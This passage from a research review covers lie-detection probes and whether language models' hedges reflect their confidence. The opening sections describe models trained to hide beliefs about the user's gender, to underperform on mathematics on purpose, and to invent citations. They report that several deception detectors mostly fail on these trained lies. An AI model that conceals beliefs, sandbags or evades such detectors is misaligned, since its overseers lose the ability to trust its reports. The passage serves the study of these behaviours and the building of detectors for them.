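Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some treat the user as female, or as male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately underperform on mathematics questions in English, or invent citations about AI safety. The training examples came from a model instructed to behave this way. The researchers kept only examples whose reasoning clearly showed the belief, and removed the instructions before training.

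The researchers had trained the models on this reasoning, so the models might simply have memorized it. They therefore tested some of the models on new tasks that depend on the belief without asking about it. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should translate the user's sentence "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form "je suis allée". The models based on Qwen 3.6 used the trained gender in 78% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60%. An earlier model, trained to treat users as female, had assumed they were male 23% of the time. On 94% of new questions, the models that underperform on mathematics reasoned about underperforming.

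A model can often answer well without using the belief, so a perfect score isn't a reasonable target here. The researchers ran these tests only on the gender and mathematics models, six of the 13. For the other seven, the evidence of belief is mainly their written reasoning.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

The study compared four lie detectors. The Apollo probe, named after the research organization that developed it, reads activations across the model's reply. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it lied. The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is another language model that reads the transcript, including the reasoning.

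All four detectors worked better on prompted lies in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Other prompts then encouraged the model either to be honest or to lie. For each detector, the rank correlation between the models' general capability and the detector's accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by capability and by detector accuracy gave the same order.

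This improvement may not show that the detector tracks belief. The honest answers to the trivia questions were generally true and the lies false, so a detector of factual errors could also have done well. The trained models are a better test because they mostly hide information about themselves or the user. The next table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest statements that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

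| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest statements. Its main problem was the cutoff, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. The scores had shifted relative to this fixed cutoff, as happened with the medical questions in different registers.

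To find out whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the researchers gave Qwen 3.5 27B, without this fine-tuning, the instructions about the user's gender in its prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance at their cutoffs, so they fail on this kind of lie even when it isn't trained in. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning weakens it.

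A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also reports poor transfer between kinds of lie. Models fine-tuned to classify statements as lies or not reached an AUROC of 0.95 on kinds included in training, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out.

The judge that read the models' reasoning did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that their method favoured it, because they selected examples in which the belief was readable in the reasoning. The hidden beliefs may still be present in the activations despite the probes' failure, because all four detectors test for signs of lying. A probe for the belief itself, such as the claim that the user is female, might succeed.

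### Checking one measure of belief against another

The judge has an advantage because testing any detector on a model with a known belief first requires another way to measure what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they could use only models whose lies some method can already catch. A belief that never appears in a model's reasoning would not have passed their checks, although a probe would be most useful for such beliefs.

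Researchers who implant a belief by training a model on synthetic documents still have to check that the model holds it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this takes essentially the same methods as checking any other belief. The training history provides some separate evidence, since the researchers know what the documents asserted. But the same procedure produced robust beliefs about golf and fragile ones about gravity, so researchers can't determine what a model believes from its training history alone.

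Another approach is to ask the model repeatedly when it has no reason to lie. A lie-detection competition described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* used consistent answers to decide what a model believed. This assumes that the model answers sincerely when it is not under pressure to lie, and that it keeps the same belief when it is. A prompt that asks for role-play might change the belief, in which case the model's later statement is not a lie.

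#### What agreement can establish

Agreement among several imperfect measures can help even when no measure is known to be right. Suppose three measures each say whether a model holds a belief. Each has a fixed accuracy, whether or not the model holds the belief, and their errors are independent. Let a measure's skill be s = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two measures,

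c₁₂ = 2 × (share of cases in which measures 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = s₁ × s₂

and so

s₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose a probe agrees with a challenge test on 74% of claims and with a test of use on 66%, and the two tests agree with each other on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the probe's skill is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. The calculation assumes only that the measures are better than guessing, and it doesn't require a list of the model's beliefs.

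The formula overestimates the accuracy of measures that make the same mistakes. If the probe and the challenge test are wrong about the same claims, they might agree 80% of the time instead of 74%. The probe's estimated accuracy then rises to about 95%, although it is no more accurate than before, and the estimate for the test of use falls from 70% to 68%.

Measures of belief often share sources of error. A check of written reasoning and a judge that reads the same reasoning can both miss a belief the model never writes down. Slocum and colleagues used one language model to judge most of their behavioural tests, so a bias in that judge could affect many results. A probe reading and the oven temperature a model writes into working code share fewer sources of error, so their agreement is more informative.

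Agreement between the measures also doesn't show what they track. On ordinary facts, it could be truth. But truth can't explain their agreement on the subtle falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted from documents, because the standard probe, the related tasks and most of the challenges all favoured the false claim. The likelihood of the text could explain the probe's reading, but would less easily explain why a model adjusts an estimate several steps removed from the claim. These cases are the best evidence from implanted claims that probe readings can track something belief-like.

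This agreement between measures may hold only in the conditions researchers tested, since a single objection from a user made the signals that Tran compared disagree. Researchers should therefore compare measures in the situation where the belief matters. Sometimes the measures will conflict because the model has no single stable belief, like the model that used the inverse cube law in calculations but rejected it in a text. A researcher can then report what the model does in each situation, but a single credence would misdescribe it.

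## What a hedge says about the model's confidence

People hedge for several reasons, some of which have little to do with how likely they think a claim is. The "probably" in "The city of Surat is probably located in India" may therefore not express the model's credence, even though it seems to.

| Hedge | Example | What the hedge affects |
|---|---|---|
| probably | Surat is probably in India. | the speaker's credence |
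| reportedly | Surat is reportedly in India. | who vouches for the claim |
| roughly | The drive from Surat to Mumbai takes roughly five hours. | the claim itself |
| I think | I think you may have the wrong city. | how blunt the sentence sounds |

A speaker can be certain that the drive takes roughly five hours, because "roughly" makes the claim true for a range of times. "Reportedly" doesn't indicate how confident the speaker is, and someone who says "I think" to be polite may be completely certain. How much speakers hedge also varies between languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, cite research showing that Japanese speakers weaken their claims to avoid sounding too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi tend to use more words that strengthen a claim.

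A language model's hedges may also be a habit it learned in training. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that models trained on internet text rarely express doubt, because most of that text sounds authoritative. Developers therefore train them on example responses that hedge. The examples are fixed, but what the model knows changes during training. An example that says "I don't know" about a fact the model does know teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure.

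Real uncertainty can come from an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, or uncertainty about how the model is supposed to respond. "It depends on what you mean" suits the first case and "I don't recall" the second, but a single credence can't distinguish these sources.

### What a plain assertion implies

"Surat is in India, but I don't believe it" is an absurd thing to say, although both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this puzzle in 1942, and it is now called Moore's paradox. The usual explanation is that people who assert a claim imply that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence conflicts with what the speaker implied by asserting the first. A pupil who reads "Surat is in India" aloud from a worksheet can add "but I don't believe it" without absurdity, because reading a sentence aloud isn't asserting it.

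A hedge reduces a speaker's commitment to a claim. "Surat is probably in India, but I'm not sure" is an ordinary remark, while "Surat is in India, but I'm not sure" sounds odd. If readers apply the same convention to a language model, an unhedged wrong answer can mislead them about the model's confidence as well as the facts.

Language models' judgments of other speakers reflect the convention that people believe what they assert, although philosophers dispute whether a model can itself assert anything. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 simple claims. For example, they told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether this made sense. Nearly all the models accepted such sentences less often than harmless ones ending in "but that's okay" and more often than contradictions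 ending in "but it isn't". People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order.

Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models more willing to accept them, so the models had not just memorized one bad phrase. When Robin read the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 points for models that didn't. This classroom setting raised acceptance of the harmless sentences by only 6 points for the models that reasoned and 15 points for those that didn't.

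Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgments by reasoning about what a speaker would say. They described 12 situations that differed in Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. The models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. The two sets of ratings often conflicted. In one situation, Robin has evidence that a claim is true but believes it is false. Most models predicted that she would deny the claim, so they predict that people assert what they believe even against their evidence. They did not predict that she would say "it's true, but I don't believe it". But when told she had said this, many of the same models judged that she could be in that situation.

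Conflicts of this kind became more common when the models reasoned first. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests they were recalling a known puzzle. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know such sentences are wrong but don't work this out from what asserting something requires of the speaker. All the judgments were about Robin, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's own unhedged sentences match its confidence.

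### How people read hedges

To interpret a model's hedge as a credence, a researcher needs to know what probability the hedge conveys. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers to multiple-choice questions with different degrees of confidence, in seven languages. Native speakers then marked the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to give its answer. Between 7 and 10 people judged each of the 80 answers in a language. These are the average ranges:

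| Language | Lowest | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.472 | 0.688 | 0.216 |
| English | 0.387 | 0.613 | 0.226 |
| German | 0.365 | 0.608 | 0.243 |
| Chinese | 0.413 | 0.656 | 0.243 |
| French | 0.372 | 0.625 | 0.253 |
| Japanese | 0.343 | 0.599 | 0.257 |
| Hindi | 0.390 | 0.680 | 0.290 |

Even a single reader typically takes an expression of confidence to cover about a quarter of the scale. Readers also disagreed with each other, and for 11% of the answers their ranges fell into separate groups with a gap between them. "I guess d." split English speakers this way. The share was highest in Japanese, at 25%, where readers disagreed about double hedges such as one that means "I can't assert it, but it may be a." The true disagreement is probably larger, because Terranova and colleagues excluded people whose ranges rose above 60% for answers meant to sound doubtful or fell below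 40% for answers meant to sound certain, and some of those people may simply have read the hedges differently.

Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the most doubtful answers than other speakers did, and Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to the most confident answers. Because GPT-5 mini wrote different expressions in each language, part of these differences may come from its wording rather than from the readers.

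The researchers then compared four measures of confidence in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the answer's letter was the best calibrated. The share of ten repeated answers that agreed came next, followed by hedges, which the researchers converted to probabilities using the human ranges. Stated percentages came last. Expressing confidence in words also seemed to disturb the underlying probabilities, whose average calibration error was 0.11 when the model gave only a letter and 0.28 when it also wrote a hedge. In free-form answers, errors were very large for both hedges (0.490) and the average probability of the answer's tokens (0.537), which partly measures how fluent the text is.

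The method puts hedges at a disadvantage because it spreads each one over a range of probabilities. Suppose readers place a hedge evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, and 70% of the answers that carry it are correct. The lower half of the range averages 0.65 and the upper half 0.75. Both are 0.05 away from 0.7, so the calibration error is 0.05 even though the hedge is right on average. Stated percentages don't have this disadvantage, so it is more striking that they ranked last.

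### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Calibration compares a hedge with the facts. Yona and colleagues argue for comparing it with the model's own state, and call a match between the two faithful uncertainty. They measure that state by sampling confidence. The researcher asks the model the same question k more times and counts how many of the answers contradict a claim A:

confidence(A) = 1 − (answers that contradict A) / k

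The decisiveness of A is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone. A response is faithful to the extent that the two agree:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|

The average covers all the claims in the response. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, give the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes two claims, the second less decisively. Suppose that none of 20 further answers contradicts the first claim and 8 contradict the second:

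| | Confidence | Decisiveness with "possibly" | Decisiveness without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama is an American politician | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Obama was born in 1961 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Faithfulness of the response | | 0.925 | 0.80 |

Dropping the hedge lowers the score even though Obama was born in 1961. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong answer all 20 times should state it without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

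Their case for faithfulness is that models can't separate their correct answers from their errors well enough to stay silent only when they are wrong. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. A model that hedges can still give those answers. Faithful hedging is also easier in principle, because it requires information only about the model, not the world.

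Decisiveness is hard to score reliably. Researchers usually have another language model do it, and the best judge Liu and colleagues found correlated with human ratings at only about 0.67.

#### The cMFG score and its baseline

A simple average of faithfulness over many answers can make a model look more faithful than it is. If a model always sounds certain and is certain 90% of the time, its average is at least 0.9 even though it never expresses doubt. Researchers therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten bands by sampling confidence and gives each band equal weight. For the model that always sounds certain, the gap between expressed certainty and sampling confidence is about 0.95 in the lowest band, 0.85 in the next and so on down to 0.05. The average gap is 0.5, so its cMFG is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

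Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence, but such a model's score depends on how it hedges. A model that made every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would have gaps between decisiveness and confidence of 0.05 to 0.45, averaging 0.25, so it would score 0.75 without tracking its confidence. A model that chose its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence, unless the researchers also show that the model hedges more when it is less confident.

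### Whether a model has its own consistent usage

Decisiveness depends on how people read hedges. A model might use "perhaps" where people would say "almost certainly", but if it always did so, a reader who knew this could still interpret it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. For each hedge, they averaged the model's sampling confidence over the sentences containing it, then tested how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge on other questions. If a model uses "perhaps" consistently and its confidence averages 0.8 with that word on one set of trivia questions, the average should be near 0.8 on new trivia questions and on mathematics.

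The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets, depending on the model. Some of the small errors arose because average confidence differed little from one hedge to another. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages for different hedges within a dataset had a standard deviation of only 8% of their mean, so the average for one hedge would have predicted the confidence behind another almost as well.

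The order of the hedges seemed steadier. If "probably" accompanied more confidence than "perhaps" on one dataset, it usually did so on others, and for most models the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. When they left out unhedged sentences, most of the correlations they reported fell sharply:

| Model | Unhedged sentences included | Hedged sentences only |
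|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In most of these models, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative about the model's confidence than which hedge it has. The confidence behind a given hedge tended to be lower on datasets where the model was less accurate, so to interpret "perhaps", a reader would need to know how hard the task was. A prompt that encouraged the models to reflect on their confidence made the hedges even harder to tell apart. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread of the hedges' average confidence fell from 22% to 15% of the mean.

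### Wrong answers without a hedge

Wrong answers often carry no hedge, which is a problem if the presence of a hedge is the main signal. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models without asking them to express confidence, and 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

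The researchers also asked each question with essential information left out. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, because they had to guess who the question was about. Yet they hedged in 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

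The figure of 75.3% depends on what Sadi and colleagues counted as a hedge. They coded "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. Some of the answers without a hedge may have contained words that most readers would call hedges. The instructions also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. And because the researchers didn't ask each question repeatedly, they can't tell how many of the unhedged errors were unfaithful rather than honest mistakes.

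### Training models to hedge faithfully

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train a model on its own answers after adding suitable hedges. They call the method faithful uncertainty tuning. For each question, they sample ten answers and measure the confidence of each one by how many of the other nine don't contradict it. A fixed scale, based on research into how people use such words, converts the confidence to a hedge. Suppose a model names three different people as the director of a film:

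| Answer | Times given | Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 6 | 5/9, or 0.56 | likely |
| Second name | 3 | 2/9, or 0.22 | unlikely |
| Third name | 1 | 0/9, or 0 | impossible |

Another model adds the hedges to the sentences, and the original model then trains on all ten. The method doesn't require correct answers, because the hedges depend only on how the model's answers vary.

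For three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this training raised cMFG on trivia questions from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. Prompting the same models to express uncertainty gave at most 0.59. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The trained models used hedges across the whole scale, so their scores didn't come from repeating one middling hedge.

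However, the scale put about a third of the trained 13-billion-parameter model's answers in the "impossible" category and another fifth in "almost impossible". A person who says "It is impossible that he directed the film" believes that he didn't, but the model's repeated answers conflict, which more likely means that it has no settled view and that each name is a guess. "I don't know, but it could be him" would describe this state better. Sampling confidence is low both when a model rejects a claim and when it has no idea, so a method that converts it directly to a hedge gives both the same hedge.

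#### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model with rewards instead of examples. The model writes several responses to each question and gives a numerical confidence for each sentence. A response gets more reward if these numbers match the sampling confidence, if it is correct, and if it is well formatted. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the responses that scored higher than others to the same question.

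The method also has the model predict how faithful its numbers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its self-assessment score is

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

If a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. A model that predicts 0.9 when the actual value is 0.5 gets a Z of 0.84 and so a multiplier of 1.84. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. Among faithful responses, training therefore favours those that the model judged accurately. In a second stage, a different language model turns the numbers into hedges.

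Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. They used a revised version of cMFG, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompt to reflect on confidence | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
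| Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt to reflect on their confidence. Qwen3-8B improved greatly with self-assessment but not without it. Its accuracy was 0.57 after training, compared with 0.55 before, whereas faithful uncertainty tuning reduced it to 0.38. However, the trained model learned to give good numbers while a second model chose the words, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can learn to use hedges well by itself.

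Either kind of training needs low-confidence examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its answers were. The planned version failed because it had filtered out the low-confidence examples. A later version without the filter separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.774, but it stated only high or low confidence.

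### Confidence that follows consistency

Developers can also train a model to predict whether its answers are correct, but Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found that such training often teaches something else. They trained ten models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option, and read the estimate with a probe trained at the same time. On new topics, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the percentages the models had stated before training.

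Yax and colleagues then compared the estimates with the consistency of the models' answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it puts all its probability on one option. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

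On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialties from those used in training. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training questions, the more the confidence resembled consistency.

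Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two things. They learn to detect how concentrated their own answers are, which works on any subject. They also learn how well they do on particular kinds of question, as an outside observer could by watching them, but this knowledge doesn't transfer to other kinds. A model trained this way may therefore sound sure of an answer on an unfamiliar subject because it would give the same answer again. Its confidence is useful evidence about what it believes, but users can't rely on it to spot a mistake the model makes every time.

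A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three supported the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The models' stated confidence predicted which answers were correct better than agreement between samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790. Stated confidence can therefore contain information that a few repeated answers don't, although the size of the advantage is uncertain with so few errors. It also varied with the wording of the request, as equivalent prompts about the same answers moved 4% to 9% of the scores across a cutoff of 0.8.

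## Using probes to interpret hedged claims

"Surat might be in Pakistan" can be true even though Surat is in India. On the simplest account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality*, a claim that something might be so is true if the speaker's own information doesn't rule it out. Someone who has only heard the city's name has no information ruling out Pakistan. A truth probe may therefore be correct in giving the sentence 0.9, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from that score that the model places Surat in Pakistan.

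### Whose information makes "might" true

Philosophers disagree about when such sentences are true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Katie says that Laura might be in the living room. Julia replies that Laura left for Hungary that morning, and Katie admits she was wrong. On the simplest account, Katie's claim was true, because her own information didn't rule out the living room. Some philosophers therefore also count the listeners' information, or that of a wider community such as scientists.

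MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, argues that this widening has no natural end. Suppose you have just seen Joe in Berkeley and hear Sally say, "Joe might be in Boston." You would probably call that false, although you wouldn't object if she said, "For all I know, Joe's in Boston." Someone who heard a recording of Sally a year later could reject her remark on the same grounds. MacFarlane concludes that the truth of a "might" sentence depends on who is assessing it. "Surat might be in Pakistan" would be true as assessed by someone who knows nothing about Surat, but false as assessed by someone who knows it is in India.

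Researchers have no agreed label for hedged sentences when they train or test a probe. But everyone agrees that the unhedged sentence "Surat is in Pakistan" is false, so researchers should give the probe that sentence instead.

### Falsehoods with a hedge attached

Adding a hedge can also change a model's answer. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) collected statements about the climate that three models had correctly called false, then hedged each one in six ways, for example with "may", a conditional, or a phrase such as "It is believed". The models changed their answer from "false" on about 25% of the hedged statements, and on about half of those with phrases like "It is believed".

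This doesn't show that the models had begun to accept the false claims. "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, because it is about people rather than the earth. Van de Sande and colleagues don't say what the right answer to a hedged falsehood is, and they counted any output other than "false" as a change, including repetitions of the question. They also compared the hedged versions only with the originals, so rewording alone may explain some of the changes.

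The researchers then asked the models to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 100, how often people make each kind of statement. The higher the estimate, the more likely the model was to stop calling the statement false. In GPT-4o, each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.071, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. The relationship was weaker in the other two models. A model's judgment of a hedged sentence may therefore partly reflect how common the sentence sounds.

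### From the hedge to a reading

A researcher who wants to know what a hedge reveals about a model can proceed as follows:

1. Extract the claim from the sentence and record the hedge separately.
2. Write several paraphrases of the claim, and a negation.
3. Take a calibrated probe reading of each sentence. Subtract the negation's reading from 1, so that it also counts as a reading of the claim.
4. Report the mean and the spread.
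5. Compare them with the range of probabilities that people attach to the hedge.

A language model can separate a sentence's hedges from its claim. Liu and Cohan used a prompt that lists the hedges without the factual content, so that "She might have been 50 when she passed away" yields only "might". A prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) removes the hedges but keeps negations, dates and quantities. Both prompts still require judgment about which words are hedges, since the "roughly" in "roughly five hours" is part of the claim. The extracted claim must also mean the same in isolation as it did in context, as *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires. "She was 50 when she passed away" fails this test until a name replaces "she".

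The hedge has to be recorded because without it a claim looks like a settled fact. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two tools that store facts from conversations for AI agents to use later. Both turned a passing remark that Alice had been promoted into an unhedged record that she was an administrator. Kwon also gave five models different versions of this false claim and had them decide on access requests. They wrongly granted 81% of requests when the claim was unhedged, but between 0% and 40% when it included "probably". Most of the models treated "reportedly" like an unhedged assertion.

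If the model based its answer on a document in the conversation, the probe's input should include that document before the claim. Otherwise, the reading will show only whether the model would accept the claim without the document. The researcher also has to calibrate the probe in the format where it will be used. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain text and used it on text in a chat format. It separated true statements from false ones almost as well as a probe trained on the chat format, but its readings were shifted by a constant amount. This shift is harmless when a researcher only compares readings with each other, but interpreting a hedged claim depends on their actual values.

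For the last step, Terranova and colleagues provide a probability curve for each phrase they tested and a tool that estimates the average probability people would attach to a new phrase. The tool's typical error is 0.075.

### Four invented cases

Suppose people take "probably" to mean a probability between 0.55 and 0.80, and an unhedged sentence to mean one of at least 0.90. These ranges and all the readings below are invented.

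| Model's answer | Three wordings | 1 − negation | Mean | Spread | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge was probably finished in 1931. | 0.66, 0.68, 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.03 | real uncertainty |
| Surat is probably in India. | 0.96, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 | hedging as manner |
| The composer was probably born in Graz. | 0.92, 0.31, 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.23 | no settled view |
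| The treaty was signed in 1843. | 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.03 | unsupported assertion |

The readings for the bridge are steady and fall within the range for "probably", so the hedge matches them. The Surat readings are also steady but well above that range. The model may have hedged there out of habit or politeness, or it may have been unsure about something other than the claim, such as which place the user meant. Models rarely point out that a question is unclear. When Sadi and colleagues left essential information out of their questions, only 27 of 471 answers noted the gap or stated an assumption first.

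The claim about the composer's birthplace has the same mean probe reading as the claim about the bridge, 0.65. But its readings depend on the wording, so the mean doesn't describe a stable credence. The probe may also have failed on some wordings. The researcher can check this by asking the model about the claim in each wording.

The model states the date of the treaty as a fact, but every probe reading suggests that it represents the claim as false. The model may be repeating something the user said or playing a role, or the probe may be wrong. Because probes did poorly on models trained to conceal their beliefs, such a reading is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model lied. A steady reading near 0.5 would suggest that the model was stating a guess as a fact.

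Testing a claim's negation as well exposes a probe that returns 0.65 for every sentence, because subtracting the negation's reading from 1 gives 0.35, which doesn't match the claim's 0.65. A probe that always returns 0.5 would still pass, so the researcher should also test a few well-known claims on the same subject, which should get readings near 0 or 1.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) already sorts answers similarly, into four groups based on both steadiness and confidence. Researchers have tested parts of the procedure above separately, but nobody appears to have tested it from start to finish. The closest work is *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, which compares calibrated probes with a model's stated probabilities rather than its hedges.

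Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, from a model's confidence to its words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trains a model to state the confidence a calibrated probe reads from its activations. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites answers with hedges that convey a chosen level of confidence. Combining the two methods could produce hedges based on a probe's reading.

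Researchers could test the procedure directly on models with implanted beliefs. They would tell some copies to sound cautious and others to sound blunt, then check whether the procedure recovered the same belief from both.

### Hedging has a direction of its own

A model's hedging can be a matter of style only if something besides its uncertainty affects its wording. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such an influence in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They had another language model estimate how decisive each answer was, and defined the answer's verbal uncertainty as 1 minus that estimate. They then computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations at the end of the questions with the most hedged answers and at the end of those with the least hedged answers.

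Adding the resulting direction to the activations made three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

Ji and colleagues compared verbal uncertainty with semantic uncertainty, which is how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.05 to 0.71, depending on the model and the questions. The low figures partly reflect how the researchers measured uncertainty. A model that says "I don't know" every time has high verbal uncertainty but no variation in meaning, even though this is a good response to a question it can't answer. The correlation of 0.05 comes from a set of questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 42.8% of the time.

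Verbal and semantic uncertainty together predicted wrong answers better than semantic uncertainty alone, with AUROC rising by between 0.005 and 0.22 in all nine combinations of model and question set. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between how much uncertainty a model expresses and how uncertain it is. But they counted refusals as not wrong, so a measure that detects refusals would also improve the predictions. In five of the nine combinations, verbal uncertainty alone did better than semantic uncertainty alone.

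Finally, they used the direction to make the models hedge more when semantic uncertainty was higher than verbal uncertainty. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the three sets of questions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | almost none | 3.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

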